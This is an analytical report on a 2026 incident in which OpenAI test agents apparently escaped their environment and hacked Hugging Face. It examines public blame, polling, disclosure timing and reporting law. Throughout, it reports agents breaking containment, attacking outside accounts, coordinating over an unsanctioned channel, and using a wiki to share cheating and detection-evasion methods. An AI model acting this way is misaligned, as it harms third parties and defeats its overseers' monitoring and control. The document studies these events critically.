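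The legal effect depends on the charge. In Bigman and colleagues' final study, 225 men considered a lawsuit for intentional discrimination and rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a human had. The participants had read that such a claim requires intent, so a lower rating for the algorithm made sense. They might still have held the company liable for negligence. Calling an AI "rogue" should help a company most against charges that require intent, as many hacking offences do, and least against a claim that it failed to supervise a dangerous product.

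The main objection to this argument is that a company can look worse if it stresses how independently its product acted, because this draws attention to its failure to control the product. Participants in Bigman and colleagues' research were angrier at a company for handing decisions to an algorithm even before the algorithm had done any harm, so the choice to rely on a machine can itself attract blame. AI companies have also warned for years that advanced models might escape human control, which makes it hard for them to call such an event unforeseeable. Each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so this excuse should grow weaker over time.

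Whether the word "rogue" helps a company also depends on what the company might have said instead. It is plainly better for the company than admitting that managers ordered the attack. It is harder to say whether it is better than "we chose a wrong setting." The company could clearly have avoided a wrong setting, but that fault is limited to one company and an engineer can fix it. A rogue model suggests a problem with the technology, and Longoni and colleagues' results imply that people would extend their suspicion to other companies' models. The company that uses the word may therefore share its blame with competitors who had nothing to do with the incident.

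On present evidence, calling a model "rogue" probably makes people less likely to suspect that the company meant to do harm, but has little effect on whether they think it was negligent. It may make them more likely to think so once they learn of earlier warnings. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same account of a break-in with one phrase changed: the model "went rogue", the model "acted against its instructions", or a wrong setting let the model out. Half of each group would also read that staff had seen similar conduct six weeks earlier. Everyone would then rate how much blame the model, the company and its staff each deserve, and say whether the company could have prevented the incident and whether it should be fined.

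If "rogue" raised blame for the model and lowered it for the company, compared with "acted against its instructions", the word would shift blame, as its critics fear. If blame for the company stayed level or rose, and people thought the company had a greater duty to keep control, the objection would be right. The study would have to be large. If ratings varied as much as in Bigman and colleagues' experiments, detecting a 12-point difference would take about 100 people per group, but detecting a 3-point difference, like the one in Awad and colleagues' representative sample, would take well over 1,000. The groups who read about the earlier warnings matter most for real incidents. If the word lowered blame only among people who hadn't read about those warnings, a company could expect it to help until the company's own timeline of events became public.

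## How people explained the Hugging Face break-in

Few members of the public seem to have followed the break-in, so most of the recorded explanations come from security researchers, journalists, politicians and people who argue about AI online. Anyone who looked into the incident would have come across their arguments, but we can't use them to estimate how many people believed each explanation.

People almost immediately dropped the theory that a hostile person or state was behind the break-in. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that neither a human hacker nor a foreign adversary was responsible. From 21 July, people argued about OpenAI's conduct, its models and, to a lesser extent, Hugging Face's defences.

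### Staged, or real and exploited

Calling the break-in a publicity stunt can mean either that OpenAI staged it or that OpenAI exploited a real accident. These two claims need separate answers.

*A big week for AI denialism*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes hostile replies to a post on the social network Bluesky. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had posted about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One user called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models" from a company that depends on investment. The columnist thought this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked a partner, the company had taken days to notice, and law enforcement had become involved.

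This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI staged the break-in, but the same column contains a better one. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help poses a "critical" risk, and the company has promised to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Staging a break-in to show off this ability would have given outsiders a reason to demand that OpenAI stop developing the model. However, the promise is voluntary, and OpenAI did not respond when Platformer asked whether the model had crossed the threshold.

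The column is less convincing about whether OpenAI exploited the break-in. It says that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but calls it doubtful that any benefit outweighs the risk of a model nobody can control. That comparison matters to a company deciding whether to cause an accident. Once the break-in had happened, OpenAI faced the consequences anyway and only had to choose how to describe it. Stressing the models' abilities could have been the best choice even if everyone at the company wished the break-in had never happened.

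None of the experts in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* said that OpenAI had staged the break-in. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert and hacker, wrote that if he had committed the same crime, lawyers, not a marketing team, would have written his press release. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, thought the story "a little too clean" because it made both companies look good. OpenAI could display a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open, collaborative safety. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, pointed out that journalists work to deadlines and may repeat a company's framing uncritically.

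Their argument is a sound use of a likelihood ratio. A company that wants to exploit an accident is more likely to write its confession like an advertisement than a company that only wants to confess. But the tone of the announcement can't show whether OpenAI staged the break-in. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". His remark can't settle the question either, because an executive would say this whether he was sincere or running a stunt.

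The timing also looked suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported on 28 July that Altman was in Washington that week to push for the rapid release of OpenAI's latest model. A break-in would help that effort only if it impressed politicians more than it frightened them, and the Washington Examiner reported that lawmakers were alarmed. Klingebiel doubted that such publicity works at all, and blamed the public backlash against AI on executives who keep calling their own products dangerous.

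Some sceptics had also recently heard a similar story. In June, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, and a cyber analyst mocked the idea that it had hacked the National Security Agency. People who remember one inflated claim have good reason to be suspicious of the next, but this time the victim, Hugging Face, had reported the break-in first.

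### Reckless testing

Hutchins thought the publicity distracted from OpenAI's recklessness. In his view, the company had weakened its models' guardrails, run the models in badly isolated environments, and monitored them too loosely to stop them when something went wrong.

Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that OpenAI had trained agents to attack computer systems, given them an impossible task and the tools for an attack, put them in an insecure environment, and then acted surprised by the result. She thought the agents' cooperation needed no special explanation either, because AI companies train agents to collaborate and advertise that they can. In her view, a lone researcher whose self-spreading program escaped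 from a poor test environment would be in serious trouble, and she saw no reason to treat OpenAI more gently. She also compared the break-in to Chernobyl, where a reactor got out of control without being intelligent.

Khlaaf said that OpenAI had not monitored its agents, but the alert in June shows that it had. The correction strengthens the case for negligence, because a company that carries on after a warning is harder to excuse than one that never received any. She also described the agents as simply pursuing the objective they had been trained on, but the outside inquiry found that they knew the attack was out of bounds.

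Hutchins accused OpenAI of recklessness in July, before the public knew about these earlier warnings. By 16 September, the warnings were in the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). An accusation that later evidence supports deserves more weight than one made to fit facts already known. But OpenAI's staff were presumably dealing with many alerts, and nobody outside the company knows how many were false alarms.

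### A model beyond its makers' control

Other commentators focused less on OpenAI's mistakes than on what its models could and would do. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) collects many of these reactions to criticise them. The most sober came from Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

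Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who ran the outside inquiry, wrote that compared with how models had cheated six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure there would be another warning shot before it was too late. Khlaaf replied on PBS that the investigators had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and that they should have said they lacked the evidence for a clear conclusion.

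The answer to Hobbhahn's question depends on how hard OpenAI had tried to contain the model. Escaping a stronger container is evidence of greater ability, but even an escape from a weak one shows what a model will do when it gets the chance. Since the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules, the break-in is fairly good evidence of a dangerous inclination, regardless of how well OpenAI had contained them. Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for checking it.

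Higgins also quotes more dramatic reactions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw the agents' messages as evidence of "a whole emergent AI society". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents". A popular blog post described a series of agent "civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI. The agents did coordinate, but "society" suggests lasting institutions and "kamikaze" suggests a willingness to die, and short-lived copies of a program may not have either in any ordinary sense.

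Platformer's columnist argued that the laboratories are responsible for how their models behave but do not fully control them. This view fits the evidence better than either Khlaaf's or the most alarmed one. It also explains why the two sides often argued about different questions, one asking who should have prevented the break-in and the other what future models might do.

### An ordinary lapse told as science fiction

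Many security specialists were unimpressed by the attack. In *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) reported on 30 July that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Experts who spoke to TechCrunch, a technology news site, said the agent might never have got out without a flaw in the test's security.

Higgins used this to criticize the coverage. By October, he wrote, reporting and research had shown that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which had followed a logical path to an outside server. He argued that journalists and researchers had panicked because they accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products were. He noted that an OpenAI engineering lead, speaking at a security conference in August, had called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security" but had also said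 that agents are limited by the privileges they can obtain. Higgins concluded that OpenAI had either permitted the access or designed the restrictions badly.

Higgins is very probably right that the restrictions were inadequate, but the model may still have acted against its makers' intentions. Weak restrictions would explain how it was able to break in, but not why it did. Higgins also wrote that the agents had coordinated as instructed, whereas the inquiry found that they had used an unsanctioned channel. His stronger point was that the inquiry did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the absence of a negligence finding doesn't clear the company.

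A more radical version of this view is that software can't want anything, so it can't rebel. One of Platformer's critics wrote that the only intent came from the prompt that started the action. The prompt did tell the models to behave like hackers, but it didn't tell them to attack another company. Another critic said the model had merely learned from science fiction and hacker stories on Reddit, though that wouldn't make the attack less harmful to the company. The columnist accepted that training data probably influences a model, but thought it more worrying if stories about dangerous machines helped produce real ones.

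The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." Anyone certain of this would start out thinking it almost impossible that a model had acted against instructions, and one press release should hardly change their mind. They would look instead for the person who gave the order, and explain the break-in as negligence, a stunt or a hostile attack. But agreeing somewhat is weaker than being certain, and many of these people may never have thought about agents that work for days without supervision.

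### Fault on Hugging Face's side

If the attack was noisy and old-fashioned, Hugging Face might have been able to stop it. The company had a duty to protect its users' data, and the Washington Examiner reported in a headline that Hugging Face said an OpenAI agent had been in its system days before the attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). That description helps Hugging Face as well as OpenAI, because people expect less of a defender facing a new kind of attack.

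In its favour, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, unlike the two organisations that Anthropic reached about intrusions by Anthropic's models. Hugging Face also had to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack, because safety restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models hindered the work. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had required those restrictions, so anyone who thinks the response was too slow could partly blame the government. None of this would reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, since a victim's weak security doesn't excuse an intrusion.

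### What focus groups made of the story

Most of the commentators already had firm views about AI companies or AI risk. The best evidence about people without such views comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. Engagious wanted to find effective messages in favour of AI safety rules.

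The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The August script described the break-in instead, and Engagious reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, although it had been public for about a month. Many were horrified. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

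Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the incident. It removed the three executives, whom conservatives may have disliked. It acknowledged that AI risks sound like science fiction and Hollywood, which Engagious thinks may have prompted the references to films. It also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. A fair test would have randomly assigned participants to the August script with or without the break-in.

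The August participants also heard only one explanation, that a model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Their horror shows how people may respond to that explanation when they have just learned of the incident from someone who wants to persuade them. It doesn't show which explanation they would have chosen if they had also heard about the earlier warnings at OpenAI or Hutchins's suspicion of the press release.

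The July result showed that a warning about AI from the head of an AI company did not convince conservatives. Such a warning should be persuasive because it appears to go against his own interest, but conservatives may have thought talk of AI's enormous power was good for business. The story of an actual break-in is harder to dismiss as sales talk, at least for someone who believes it happened.

### Polls before and after

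Pollsters do not appear to have published any representative survey on whether people had heard of the break-in, which explanation they favoured or whether they believed OpenAI's account. YouGov came closest when it asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when AI systems gain unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing.

| Most responsible | Share of Britons |
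|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

These figures add up to 99 percent, so YouGov probably didn't offer the AI itself as an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people blame the AI, but it shows that they choose the company by a wide margin when they have to choose among humans and institutions. Some may think the company was careless, and others that a company should answer for its products even when it was careful. People over 65 were more likely than others to blame the engineers (21 percent), but they blamed the company about as often as everyone else did.

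In the United States, opinion of AI as a whole hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55 percent of adults in March and 53 percent in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times. Opinion had become much more negative in the year before the break-in, when the share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent.

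The two polls can rule out only a large effect. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the September poll was about as precise, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.7 points. If a quarter of adults had heard of the break-in and one in eight of those had switched to expecting more harm than good, the national figure would have risen by about 3 points, which is within that margin. Other news about AI over the same six months could also have offset an effect.

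Other surveys don't settle this either. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42 to 46 percent between September and early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51 to 45 percent, so alarm about the break-in was probably no longer spreading. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in summer 2026, but much of that increase may have come before July.

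In September, Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Its March release has no matching question, so we can't tell whether the break-in raised the second figure. The question also leaves out carelessness, so someone who thinks OpenAI negligently let its agents loose doesn't clearly belong in either group. Concern about agents was not trivial, since 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

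The Annenberg Public Policy Center may have the best chance of measuring the break-in's effect on public opinion, because its last round of interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17 percent of Americans in that survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected a negative one. If Annenberg interviewed the same people again and asked whether they had heard of the break-in, it could compare how opinions changed among those who had and those who hadn't. People who follow such news would still differ from the rest, but this comparison would be much better than one between two separate national averages.

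### How the predictions did

The evidence can test some predictions from research on trust, conspiracy belief and blame, but rarely well. Several of the "supported" verdicts below rest on what commentators said, and journalists choose commentators partly because they hold strong views. Khlaaf, for instance, had pressed for much stricter safety rules while she worked at OpenAI, and Cotra had already expected very rapid advances, so it isn't surprising that each saw the break-in as confirmation, but the public's reactions may be less predictable.

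| Prediction | Basis | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people would have no settled explanation | Oliver and Wood on invented conspiracy theories | Supported | Most of Engagious' participants had not heard of the break-in, but they were not a national sample |
| The theory of a hostile attacker would fade after 21 July | Bayes' rule | Supported | The critics in Platformer, Straight Arrow and Higgins all argue about OpenAI; no poll asked |
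| An obvious benefit to OpenAI would encourage talk of a stunt | Claims after the CrowdStrike outage | Supported | Hostile replies on Bluesky; the named experts alleged exploitation, not staging |
| People would fit the incident into arguments they were already having | The Iberian blackout | Supported | Khlaaf and Cotra; no evidence from the wider public |
| The company would take most of the blame when no human approved each step | Awad and colleagues | Supported | 56% of Britons blamed the company in YouGov's poll |
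| The people closest to the machine would take the blame | Elish on moral crumple zones | Contradicted | Only 14% of Britons blamed individual researchers or engineers, though no individual was publicly identified as responsible |
| One failure would make the public as a whole more negative about AI | Slovic; Longoni and colleagues | Contradicted | Little change in Quinnipiac University Poll's figures and an improvement in Navigator Research's; an effect among people who knew of the break-in remains possible |
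| Suspicion of a hidden, worse event would grow after the September disclosure | Keeley; Bayes' rule | Untested | No poll asked before or after |
| People who suspected the model would also suspect the company | Zhao and colleagues | Untested | No poll asked the same people about both |
| Calling the model "rogue" would not clear the company of negligence | Research on blaming machines | Untested | Experts objected to the word, but nobody varied it in an experiment about the break-in |

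## Disclosure: what to say before the cause is known

OpenAI announced its part in the break-in one day after its staff made the connection. Over the next two months, journalists, volunteers and another affected company revealed much of what the announcement had left out, and the omissions themselves became news.

A disclosure is prompt if it comes soon after the company learns of an event. It is complete if it contains every fact that would change a reasonable outsider's view of the event. It is candid if it doesn't lead people to believe something the company knows or suspects is false. A candid statement can leave out a lot, as long as readers can tell what is missing.

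A company often can't manage all three at once. If it waits for all the facts, it can't be prompt. OpenAI's technical report came 36 days after its first statement. But a company that hurries may present a guess as a finding. On 21 July, OpenAI called its findings preliminary but also wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. The outside inquiry later corrected that claim. An account can also be complete without being candid. The self-driving car company Cruise played regulators a video of a crash without pointing out the worst part.

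### What fills a silence

In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour about a subject varies with its importance to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

R ∼ i × a.

Because importance and ambiguity multiply, there should be no rumour if either is zero. People don't exchange theories about a fault in a stranger's printer, however mysterious it is, or about the date of an election, however important. A company can do little to make a serious AI incident less important, but it can make the incident less ambiguous.

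Allport and Postman didn't test this formula by measuring both factors. In their best-known experiments, people passed a description of a picture from one to the next, which shows how a rumour changes but not how widely it will spread. Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick came closer to a test in 1955. They had the head of a girls' school take pupils out of class without explanation, and found that rumours spread most where the event was both puzzling and important to the girls. Ralph Rosnow's review of the later research gave anxiety a larger role than the formula does. The formula is a reasonable guide to when rumours will spread, but it can't be used to calculate how much they will.

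A first statement may leave much of the ambiguity unresolved. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a former OpenAI board member and one of the company's founders were asking for a much fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 25 July, the company acknowledged that "speculative details" were circulating, according to *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (ITPro, 2026).

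A wrong statement can be worse than an incomplete one, because people keep using a first account after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. They remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke or the explosions. They did this less when the messages also included evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation for the fire.

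Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most of a false claim's influence, but not all of it. Corrections worked less well if the claim came from a credible source or had gone uncorrected for some time, and better if the original source made the correction. Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci (2013) found that people's trust in whoever made the correction also mattered, but that source's expertise made little difference. This puts AI companies at a disadvantage, because they have plenty of expertise but lack public trust.

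Most of these experiments used invented stories in which the readers had no stake. Some of the effect may also be reasonable. Saoirse Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen argued in 2020 that someone who doubts the source of a correction should keep some belief in the original claim. Still, the arson result is a good reason not to guess at a cause. A company that names one too early may have to withdraw it before it can offer another, and corrections work worst when they give no alternative explanation.

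### The argument for going first

The argument for early self-disclosure, in which an organisation announces its own failure before others reveal it, has four premises:

1. Outsiders will probably find out anyway.
2. The same news does more damage when someone else breaks it.
3. The company can say something true and useful before it knows the cause.
4. Speaking early costs less than the damage it avoids.

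If all four hold, the company should speak early even if it cares only about itself.

Researchers have mostly tested whether bad news does more damage when someone else breaks it. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) gave mock jurors a trial in which the defendant had a criminal record. The jurors were less inclined to convict if his own lawyer mentioned the record before the prosecutor could, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) showed that people also found a company more credible when it announced its own crisis. But going first has a drawback. When Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) tested the tactic on journalists, the journalists found the spokesperson more credible but were also more interested in the story.

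These experiments each involved one damaging fact and varied only who revealed it. A real company chooses which facts to announce, and a later revelation can undo the benefit of an earlier confession. Participants in such studies also usually have no history with the company. An admission should still persuade people who distrust the company, because it goes against the company's interest, but they have more reason to wonder what else it has to admit.

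A company gains by announcing an incident itself only if the chance that others will expose it is high enough. If an announcement does 60 percent as much damage as exposure, that chance must be above 60 percent. A company that follows its own interest will therefore announce incidents that a victim has already noticed and keep quiet about those nobody else could find. The public can learn about these hidden incidents only from the company, so self-interest gives the company the least reason to disclose where disclosure would be most useful.

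A company with many secrets is more likely to have one exposed. If ten hidden incidents each have an independent 20 percent chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real discoveries aren't independent, because one find sets people looking for others. Researchers announced on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Within five days, investigators had found more than ten other websites that the agents had used (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*).

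Admitting uncertainty is fairly safe if the speaker is specific. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India, some with a range and others with a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. A range barely affected trust, while a verbal warning reduced it somewhat more. Saying "between three and six organisations" should therefore do less harm than saying "we aren't sure how many". But the figures were mostly official statistics, and nobody was under suspicion. People may be less forgiving of a company that is uncertain about its own guilt, such as one that says it doesn't know whether its staff ignored a warning.

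Stating uncertainty also protects the speaker if the facts change. In a small online trial by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022), people read either a confident or a more cautious announcement about a Covid vaccine, then information that conflicted with it. Confidence fell further among those who had read the confident version.

Candour can still have disadvantages in the short run. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes for *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

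The same trade-off is harder for an AI company to accept. Lower acceptance means lost sales this quarter, while the extra trust may come slowly and benefit the whole industry. The health authorities also weren't selling the vaccine, so people had less reason to look for a motive behind their openness. The result about vague reassurance probably applies better to AI companies, since a distrustful reader learns nothing from a reassurance that every company would give.

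### When candour backfires

A confession can look like marketing. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams (2003) repeated the courtroom experiment but had the opposing lawyer tell jurors that the early admission was a tactic, and its benefit disappeared. People could dismiss OpenAI's statement of 21 July in the same way, because it included an invitation to apply for access to the company's models. Security teams did need to know how capable the models were, but the company could have published the invitation a month later.

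Sceptical readers can mistake revisions for lies. On 21 July, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models it named as "pre-release", and a week later it called the model a research prototype it had never intended to release. Readers could suspect that the company had changed its story to protect an upcoming product. But OpenAI put the new description in a dated update above the original text, so anyone could compare the two. Hugging Face handled a correction less well. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face "quietly" changed its own post to make clear that the agents had not compromised the infrastructure of another company, Modal Labs. The correction was fair to Modal, but readers who noticed the unmarked change might wonder what else had changed.

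Details can also help attackers. A company shouldn't describe a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it, and security researchers generally accept this. But security doesn't justify withholding when an attack began, how many organisations it reached, or who received warnings, because no attacker could do much with those facts.

### What OpenAI revealed, and what others revealed

After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI disclosed whose models had done it. OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the public something it didn't yet know. But its first statement didn't mention that its own alert had come three days after Hugging Face's post. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave the date of the alert.

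On 28 July, Modal's technology chief told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. The company said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

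In August, OpenAI was the first to reveal several facts that hurt it. Two of its staff told a security conference on 5 August that agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The technical report of 26 August also disclosed warnings that staff had received in May and June. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these facts, so OpenAI was probably not just confirming what others already knew.

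September was much worse for the company. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used wiki for programmers, using it to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. Outside researchers had found the edits in late August. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation.

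OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It argued that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and that the industry had no standard for reporting models that misbehave without causing a security breach. The distinction is reasonable, since the agents had mostly left messages on a site that anyone could edit. But it explains only why the report on Hugging Face omitted the wiki, and OpenAI could have published a separate report.

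It is harder to judge whether OpenAI misled anyone. If officials learned of the wiki only in August, the company's assurance of 28 July was honest at the time. The outside researchers suspected that staff had known earlier, because the agents' edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. Nolan adds that two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer. A refusal, though not a lie, is hard to reconcile with a claim to have shared what was relevant.

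OpenAI did not say why it had not disclosed the other websites that investigators found that week. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that the company had not contacted him.

Another discovery followed on 17 September. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that an independent researcher had found signs that agents had tested Hugging Face's defences as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the 13 May event, but researchers said the activity went beyond what the report described. Nobody found evidence that the May activity had succeeded or was part of the July break-in.

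The same article mentions an incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's employees realised that their AI was responsible only after outside researchers had found the activity. If so, OpenAI wasn't hiding this incident, because it didn't know about it. An omission that looks like a cover-up may be a failure of monitoring, which suggests negligence more than deceit.

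The reported staff warnings support negligence more directly. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the break-in, that they worried nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new precautions followed. The headline's "ignored" is therefore not quite right. The executives considered the warning and refused to act on it, which is worse for the company than not reading it. In November, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people who said that staff had raised concerns about security practices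 before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Those concerns predate the agents by years, so they are weaker evidence about the tests.

By the end of September, there was good evidence that OpenAI had left out some incidents and failed to notice others. None of the incidents that outsiders revealed was as severe as the break-in. Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the activity on the additional websites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

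### How an incomplete account became Cruise's scandal

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Because the human driver had started the accident, Cruise could have expected some sympathy.

Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff at those meetings knew or should have known about the dragging. They played or tried to play a video of the crash, which a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted, and did not point out that the taxi had moved again. The firm found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision,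 and that they had relied on the video to show what had happened. It did not conclude that the staff had intended to deceive.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the car's safety. The chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road-safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000 for that. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing the cost and growing competition, so the omission doesn't fully explain the closure.

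Everything Cruise stressed was true, but in the hours after the crash it made the mistake of defending itself against the accusation it could answer and saying nothing about the one it couldn't. A company runs the same risk if it says "our model acted against its instructions" and doesn't mention earlier warnings. Cruise's omission was more serious than anything established about OpenAI's, because Cruise left out information about a person's injuries when it spoke to the officials responsible for its permits.

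### What the law requires

Laws can require a company to report an incident it would rather keep quiet, but under current laws those reports go to officials. Of the rules in the table, only OpenAI's voluntary ones, published on 16 September, provide for a public account of each case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how they work.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
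|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | No; the office publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The law doesn't require the company to publish it; the office issues yearly reports |
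| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; in the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misaligned conduct that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 business days if ready, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | The public | Yes |

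The European reporting deadlines come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Nolan attributes limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55, but that article contains no number of days. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, companies should also follow an incomplete first report with updates and a final version, which is a sensible way to balance speed and completeness.

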